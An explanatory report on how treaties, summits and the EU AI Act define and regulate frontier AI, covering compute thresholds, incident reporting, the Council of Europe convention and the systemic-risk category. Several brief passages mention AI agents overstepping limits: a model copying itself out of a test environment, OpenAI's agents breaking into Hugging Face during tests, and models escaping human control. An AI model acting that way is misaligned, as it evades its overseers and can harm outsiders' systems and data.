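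The leaders set no threshold and did not define a frontier model. Presumably the new institution would do both as part of setting standards, but the leaders asked only that states explore creating it. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, whereas under MIRI's draft treaty an oversized training run is illegal and could, as a last resort, lead to a military strike. States may find it easier to agree on a threshold when the consequences of crossing it are this mild. The leaders also demanded testing only from deployment onward. If deployment means release to customers, a company could train the example model and use it internally for a year without any outside test.

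The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China, where most of the largest developers are based. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, notes that India, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign either. France was also not among the first signatories, so none of the governments that hosted the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits had signed at the launch. Other leaders can still sign.

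### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The American and Chinese governments have been holding separate negotiations with each other. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments added a way to report incidents.

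The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". By the American account, the two sides also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither government explained what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other.

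The White House's new name for AI as a whole, "super intelligence", makes a definition harder to write because the draft treaties reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. An American judge could read the word in a treaty either way, and so could an official deciding whether an intrusion by an ordinary AI agent is an "SI incident".

Chinese texts don't use the term consistently. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official account of the September talks, uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout, even when paraphrasing Trump. In 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), which covers the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi talks about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence, a few lines apart.

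The Shenzhen account has little substance. In the English version, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention military AI or testing models before release. A week earlier, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing methods.

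### What officials said afterwards

Trump told NBC on the day of his meeting with Xi that they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed the definition, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no further details on what these would be, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them.

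Bessent went further in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

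Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. A drone that chose its own target on a routine patrol would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts. Lawyers can interpret that wording, but a legislature that wanted to carry out the Shenzhen understanding would have only a television interview as its source.

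### Red lines, thresholds and graded levels

Even governments that want a shared definition would still have to choose what kind of definition to use. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. Their examples include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. Bans like these would not become outdated when developers learned to train the same model with less compute, and criminal law already works largely by prohibiting acts.

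Cloud services routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises, so a ban on self-replication would need an exception for copying that the operator has authorised, and probably a rule on how specific the authorisation must be. Regulators can also act on a banned behaviour only after it happens, unless they can test for it beforehand. By late November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, governments had announced no such agreement.

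The Call for Control's capability thresholds could apply earlier, but states would have to trust one another's tests, and such trust is scarce. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. The Tribune's commentary urges India, which is outside the talks, to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle both terms between themselves.

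Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing, has proposed graded risk levels that states could revise. States would then not need to agree on a single line between safe and dangerous. A low level might call for an exchange of information, for instance, and a high one for a halt. However, states would have to agree on several boundaries and on who may move them. Each revision would also have to be carried into national law, through a reference that updates automatically or a minister's order, or the levels would soon differ from country to country.

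The Trump administration opposes international regulation. VOA reported that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, the same week he announced guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are an agreement between the two governments that no outside body enforces. At home, the administration relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies still largely police themselves, as they do under the Seoul commitments.

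The United States has also taken this position to the G20. In September its members endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which favour rules for each sector and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. Eastland reports that China and Russia endorsed them too, and that leaders will be asked to adopt the principles in December at Trump's golf club near Miami. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for this approach, urging governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. Regulating only actual harm spares harmless models, but like any test based on harm caused, it applies too late to prevent that harm.

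Leaders or ministers of four G20 members, Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye, also signed the Call for Control that month. These countries can reconcile the two texts only by reading the principles as limiting national regulators but not an international one. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain intends to use its own G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, so this reading may soon be tested.

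### What Chinese law already offers

Chinese law classifies AI mainly by the service a company offers. Separate rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and, since July 2026, services that simulate human interaction. The 2023 generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a company that trained the example model and kept it in-house.

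A stricter category covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The category concerns political influence, so a model that could help build a weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law with a compute threshold, but China has not enacted it.

The closest match to an incident threshold is in China's cybersecurity rules. The rules sort incidents into four grades, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report those in the top three. An incident reaches the lowest of these three if, for example, it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. The top grade starts at 100 million yuan or 100 million people. The rules should cover an intrusion by an AI agent as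 well as one by a person, but they would not cover an agent that escaped its test environment and did no measurable damage.

### Do reporting laws have to come first?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Belfield proposed a similar order for training rules, in which countries would first require notification of large runs and an international agency would later harmonise the rules. Both proposals start at the national level because a government can't share information it doesn't have.

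History only partly supports this order. The Tribune argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. But the hotline agreement listed no incidents and provided only for use in an emergency. The two governments did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. They needed no reporting law for companies because their own armed forces held the weapons. Companies hold the AI models, so Triolo's point is stronger for AI than it would have been for nuclear weapons.

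The International Health Regulations of 2005 are a better comparison, since outbreaks also begin outside government. A state must notify the World Health Organization of certain diseases, such as smallpox, in every case. For other events, it answers four questions, including whether the event is serious and whether it is unusual, and must notify if at least two answers are yes. The regulations set this threshold first, then gave states five years to build the surveillance they needed to apply it. Most missed the deadline, so many countries could not reliably detect the events they had to report, although they knew from the threshold what they needed to build.

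How much a reporting law adds depends on who notices the incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The hospital's government would hear of such an attack even if no AI company reported it. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. If a model copies itself out of a test environment and the developer catches it an hour later, the developer may be the only one who knows.

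Triolo is therefore right about laboratory accidents but too strict about harm to outsiders. China's four grades would give negotiators a starting point for incidents that harm outsiders, with figures both sides could debate now. For laboratory accidents, China's rules depend on damage, and the United States appears to have no federal reporting law. California requires some reports from frontier developers, but the state government does not run the channel to Beijing.

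## The Council of Europe convention and the OECD definition of AI

Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI that will bind its parties once it takes effect. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention defines an AI system but has no category for dangerous training.

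The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed twenty states and the EU as signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention could not enter into force before February 2027 even if four states had ratified the next day. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force and with the consent of every party.

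Each party must take measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention contains no compute threshold or capability test for judging that risk. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more specific draft from June 2022, which had a level of "significant" risk and two kinds of unacceptable risk. One kind led directly to a ban, and the other led to a full or partial ban if nothing else would reduce the risk. The negotiators had dropped all of these categories by January 2023, and because they met in confidence, outsiders cannot document why.

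The preamble mentions "further instruments" on specific issues, so the parties could later add a protocol on dangerous training. Amending the convention itself, including its definition of AI, requires the acceptance of every party.

### The same definition in three texts

The drafters took their definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD had revised it in November 2023 to keep up with generative AI and to bring the wording closer to the rules then being written in the EU and Japan. The EU's AI Act uses most of the same words. All the versions begin with a "machine-based system" and continue as follows.

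| Part | OECD until 2023 | OECD since 2023 | Convention, Article 2 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Operation | makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | unchanged | unchanged |
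| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may" replaces "can" | unchanged |
| Autonomy | systems "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" | unchanged | a condition: "designed to operate with varying levels" |
| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | systems vary in it | unchanged | a system "may exhibit" it |

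Dropping "human-defined" probably changed the definition's scope the most. As the OECD explains, nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a language model such as ChatGPT. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that such a model had no human-defined objectives and so wasn't an AI system.

The other revisions of 2023 mostly made the text clearer. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs but regards it as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the old definition arguably covered generated text already. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. The convention's change from "can" to "may" also looks harmless, since it is hard to think of a system that meets the first wording but not the second.

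The AI Act makes a larger change by turning autonomy from a description into a condition. It also uses the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels", which the OECD had abandoned because it could suggest that a single system's autonomy had to vary over time. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in effect reject that reading by accepting any system with a reasonable degree of independence. A program that needs a person to type in data is independent enough if it then produces an output that nobody exactly specified. Almost any system that infers its outputs would meet the condition, so it excludes very little. Adaptiveness, meaning the ability to keep learning in use, is optional.

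On their wording alone, the convention and the AI Act cover nearly the same systems, including many that no one considers dangerous. The Commission gives a spam filter as an example of an AI system, and a spam filter meets the definition as fully as a chatbot built on the example model.

The definitions may not continue to match. The convention copies the wording that the OECD adopted in 2023 and has no clause adopting later revisions. If the OECD revised its definition again, the convention would keep the old one until every party accepted an amendment, and the EU would have to change its AI Act separately.

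Under the treaty's explanatory report, parties may specify the definition further in their own law "without limiting its scope" (Council of Europe, 2024). A statute could, for instance, list examples of AI systems, but it could not leave out a technique that Article 2 covers.

### What the Commission leaves out

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Article 3(1) of the Act therefore serves as the domestic version of the convention's Article 2 for the only ratifying party. How officials read the definition matters because a tool that isn't an AI system falls outside much of the Act, whose prohibitions carry fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved draft guidelines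 on it four days later and issued the final text in July.

Both the convention's explanatory report and the AI Act's recitals distinguish AI from simple software that follows rules written entirely by people. The guidelines go further and place four groups of systems outside the definition:

- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or drawing a chart of past sales.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula.
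- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.
- Systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including machine learning that stands in for part of a weather simulation or allocates bandwidth on a satellite.

Some of these systems learn from data. The European Commission concedes that those in the last group can infer, which is the central word in the definition, but excludes them because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that many years of established use are one sign of this. It excludes simple predictors because of their performance. Article 3(1) mentions neither age nor performance. Under a test of age, a technique could also stop counting as AI merely because it had become familiar.

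A bank might use logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to assess loan applicants. A computer uses past loans to work out how much weight to give factors such as income and debts, then estimates how likely a new applicant is to repay. This system seems to meet the definition in Article 2, because it infers a prediction from its input and the prediction influences a decision. The convention's drafters mention decisions on creditworthiness among the uses that could harm people's rights.

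The guidelines name logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, but the wording is ambiguous and may exclude either every such model or only systems that make the calculation faster. If it excludes them all, the EU has arguably limited the scope of the treaty's definition, which the explanatory report doesn't allow. Neither document settles the matter, because the guidelines aren't binding and leave the final decision to the EU's Court of Justice, and the explanatory report isn't an authoritative interpretation of the convention. The EU could also reply that other laws protect the applicant, since its declaration mentions that such laws may contribute.

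Rule-based systems raise a similar difficulty. The Commission says that an early medical program that draws conclusions from knowledge written down by doctors is AI, and it lists searching among the methods such systems use. Yet it excludes the chess program, which also searches and relies on human knowledge. In its guidelines, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and offers no exhaustive list, so a company with a borderline product has to argue its own case.

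These disputes hardly matter for frontier developers, because nobody could plausibly call a large language model basic data processing. The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the guidelines do not cover. The convention's requirements for the most capable models depend much more on its rules about scope.

### What each party may decide

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, which include most frontier developers most of the time, each party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and may change it at any time.

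The declarations already differ. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU's declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, but doesn't mention training. The Council of Europe says suitable measures can include voluntary ones. If the United States ratified and chose this option, it might point to the White House Accord, but it would still have to show that the accord addressed risks to human rights.

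Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two options clearly, because even a state that applies the principles has wide discretion over how to do so. The early drafts covered both private and public actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The negotiators removed these rights and the direct regulation of companies.

A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. These exemptions apply to particular uses of a model, so if a developer supplied the example model to both an intelligence agency and a hospital, the hospital's use would still be covered. Ordinary police work is also covered unless national security is at stake.

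The exemption for research matters most for dangerous training. The explanatory report counts building a model and fine-tuning an existing one as parts of an AI system's lifecycle, so the convention could cover training. But Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and remain exempt, provided it tested the model safely and didn't release it. The tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would be harder to exempt, at least if the agents could reach people's private data.

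Once a developer makes the system available, the convention should in principle apply to its design and development as well. This gives a developer that plans a release some reason to take care from the start. But the convention doesn't address models that are dangerous before release, and it doesn't specify whether use only by a company's own staff counts as making a system available.

Article 16 comes closest to a ban. It requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party judges what is incompatible and whether a milder measure would be enough. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and recommends regular reviews so that a government can lift a ban. One country could ban a use of AI that its neighbour permitted,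 and both would comply with the convention. The article also concerns uses of AI, so a government could complete its assessment without considering a training run.

The convention does limit one common source of variation by forbidding reservations, except one for federal states. A federal government that used the exception would still be bound itself. In areas where its states or provinces make the law and the constitution doesn't oblige them to act, it would only have to inform them of the convention and encourage them to carry it out. This could matter in the United States, where states such as California have passed their own AI laws.

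### Was the flexibility worth it?

According to Stoyanova, the committee that studied a possible treaty in 2020 gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The drafters later added that governments know their own legal systems and circumstances best. A list of dangerous systems written in 2020 would have become outdated, since it would have predated ChatGPT.

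The evidence so far gives less support to the argument about willingness. Countries with very different approaches to AI signed the flexible text, but more than two years later only the EU had ratified it. This is weak evidence against the argument, because ratification is often slow and a stricter text might have attracted no signatures.

Civil society groups complained that the involvement of countries such as the United States had weakened the safeguards and helped to shut the groups out of the drafting. Their claim about American influence is hard to test because the states' positions remain secret, but the published drafts show that the safeguards became weaker.

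Stoyanova nevertheless defends leaving out risk levels, because it lets the convention avoid arguments over vague exceptions like those in the AI Act. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as examining asylum claims, but a listed system can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, which may be the case if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. The criticism of the Act is fair, but it is weaker as a defence of the convention. Under the Act, a regulator can at least tell a company that its system is on the list and demand a reason for not treating it as high-risk. The convention gives regulators no such list and places no direct duties on companies.

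All three texts define AI in nearly the same words and would classify a frontier chatbot as AI, but coverage still differs. Suppose Norway and Ukraine both ratify the convention, and a company sells the same chatbot to private employers in each country. Norway would have to apply the convention's principles to the company, while Ukraine could rely on other measures, possibly including a voluntary code. Both governments would have to report to the other parties within two years, and both could truthfully say they had carried out the treaty.

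## The European Union's category of models with systemic risk

Unlike the Council of Europe convention, the EU's AI Act has a category for the most capable models. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act doesn't ban any model for being too capable, and a company may train and sell a model in this category as long as it manages the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies directly.

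### Capability first, risk second

The category depends on three definitions that refer to one another, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can form part of many other products. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk is specific to those capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread through the products that companies build on the models.

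Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Nobody has to show first that the model could cause a particular harm. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but only as a defence.

The capability test resembles the wording of the Bletchley Declaration but omits the troublesome word "today's". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the standard rises as the best models improve. Its examples of systemic risk include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. It also warns that a model behind the state of the art can pose such risks because of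 its reach or its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission's power to add models to the category by decision is meant for these cases.

Only general-purpose models can qualify for the category. A specialised model that designs proteins would probably be excluded even if it could help someone make a toxin. The Bletchley signatories, by contrast, included narrow systems with harmful abilities in their description of frontier AI.

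### What 10^25 FLOP proves

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is still capability, so a company may try to show that a model above the threshold isn't among the most capable, and a model below it may belong to the category anyway. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, has no procedure for rebutting its presumption.

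In practice, companies probably rely mainly on the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because they can work out when a model will cross it. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, or of learning that it will. The 400-billion-parameter example model would pass 10^25 FLOP about 18 days into its 65-day training run. Its developer would have known this from the plan for the run, so the two weeks would start before the model passed the threshold.

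A company whose model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3 did, has no such date. It would have to compare the model with its best rivals to find out whether it had to notify the European Commission, and Article 51 sets no score that counts as a match. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition" and describes the duty to notify only in terms of compute, which is narrower than the duty in Article 52. The Commission can still designate a capable model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but it has to find out about the model first.

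The Act specifies some counting rules that the draft treaties leave open or set differently. Article 3 counts "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Read literally, "assignment" would include storing a result, which the standard formula leaves out. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds together the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the total includes compute that another model uses to write training material.

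### Contesting the label

When notifying the European Commission, a company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under Article 52, the company can apparently dispute only the risk, not the model's capabilities. The Commission says in its FAQ that a company may also argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This reading fits Article 51 better, because if companies could not contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities, compute would in effect become the test, rather than capabilities.

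A company that contests the label must still meet the duties while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that waited for an answer before testing its model could have been in breach for months.

Timing also matters because the most capable models keep improving. GPT-4 is above the threshold and was among the most capable models of 2023, but a new model with the same abilities would now be far behind the best ones, so its developer would have a good argument against classification. The developer of an older model may find it harder to use the same argument, because Article 52 only mentions arguments presented with the notification. It has no express procedure for reconsidering a correctly notified model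 that rivals later overtake.

A company whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative does have a way back. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission bases these designations on Annex XIII of the Act, which lists:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
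- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results in tests of ability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The recital text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models* gives several of these criteria as examples. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a company can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. Reach is also a different kind of criterion from the rest, because a weak but popular chatbot could score higher on it than a dangerous model with fifty customers.

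The Commission can act alone or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began to apply, treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final threshold excludes many smaller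 models that the draft would have covered.

In its FAQ, the Commission links the figure of 10^23 FLOP to models with a billion parameters and large datasets. By the standard formula, such a model would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure, more than the example model's 15 trillion. The figure is only indicative, so a speech transcription model could exceed it and still be too narrow to qualify, and a more versatile model could qualify with less compute. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a smaller or more efficient variant still counts if the larger model behind it met the test, so developers can't avoid the definition by shrinking a large model.

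The guidelines also decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The Commission's indicative line is one third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that is:

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The second company's post-training run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the limit, so the company does not become a provider. It would become one if it used the same amount of compute to post-train the sparse version of the model, which took a tenth of the compute to train.

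| Training | FLOP | Relevant limit | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 | General-purpose, with systemic risk presumed |
| Sparse version | 3.6 × 10^24 | 10^23 and 10^25 | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk |
| Post-training of the example model | 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Second company is not a provider |
| Same post-training of the sparse version | 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Second company becomes a provider |

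The second company therefore takes on duties for modifying the smaller model but not for modifying the one that the Act presumes to be more capable. The rule measures how much of a model's training is new, not how dangerous the result is. A company could also post-train the example model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stay under the limit, even though a model trained from scratch with that amount would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

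The Commission chose a high threshold to spare the many companies that adapt existing models. This makes sense for most of them, since a firm that teaches a model insurance vocabulary doesn't create a new systemic risk. A short post-training run that removes a model's safeguards is a harder case. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, judged case by case, and the one-third figure only raises a presumption, so the Commission could still count such a run as a significant change. If it doesn't, the first developer remains the provider of the original model but can do little about copies that other people have downloaded and changed.

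Anyone who modifies a model and exceeds the limit must document only their own changes and new training data. This is practical, since the first developer may never have shared information about the rest of the model.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the paperwork, but they lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. Providers in the systemic-risk category owe four more duties under Article 55:

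- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks
- to document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay"
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The second duty, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers risks from development as well as from sale. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers to deal with cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Article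 55 doesn't specify what level of risk is unacceptable.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write a framework describing how they will manage systemic risk, and they normally send the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, which the law requires "without undue delay". A signatory has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

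Signatories must also allocate responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must assign people to oversee the risk, own it, provide support and monitoring, and provide assurance. These people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report interprets the code using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, including the ordinary meaning of single terms, and adds a checklist. A provider that follows this advice relies on a report that interprets a voluntary code, which is itself based on a statute. The meaning can shift at each step, even though all three texts come from Brussels.

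The code leaves the most important definition to the companies. For each systemic risk, a signatory normally defines its own risk tiers, or levels of danger. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory then decides which level it will accept and explains why. One company might stop when its model can help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, while another might continue until its model can help someone with no training.

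Each company sets its own risk tiers, much as sixteen companies promised to do in Seoul, but the Commission can now examine them. If it finds a company's tiers too lenient, it can argue that the company has breached Article 55, even if the company followed its own policy. Because the code sets no common tiers, the company could still reply that it followed the code. Fixed tiers would be easier to enforce, but experts writing them in early 2025 would have had to guess which AI abilities would matter by late 2026.

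Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

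The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order corrective measures and keep a model off the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

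Three weeks after gaining these powers, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

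The news site Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies and that some of the companies were Chinese, though the report seems to merge the two sets. A request doesn't establish that a company has broken the law. As of early December 2026, no fine or recall under the chapter appears to have followed.

Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Recalling a model would be straightforward if it runs only on its developer's servers, but difficult if people have already downloaded it.

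The Commission's capacity is a reasonable worry. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission also faces political pressure. Soares reports that President Trump warned of "a very big price" after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, argued that it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That focus would suit a small team and fit the purpose of the systemic-risk category.

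### Where a single text still varies

The AI Act is a regulation, so no national parliament had to rewrite Article 51 as national law. The Commission also supervises general-purpose models itself, so companies in Lisbon and Warsaw are subject to the same official interpretation as well as the same text.

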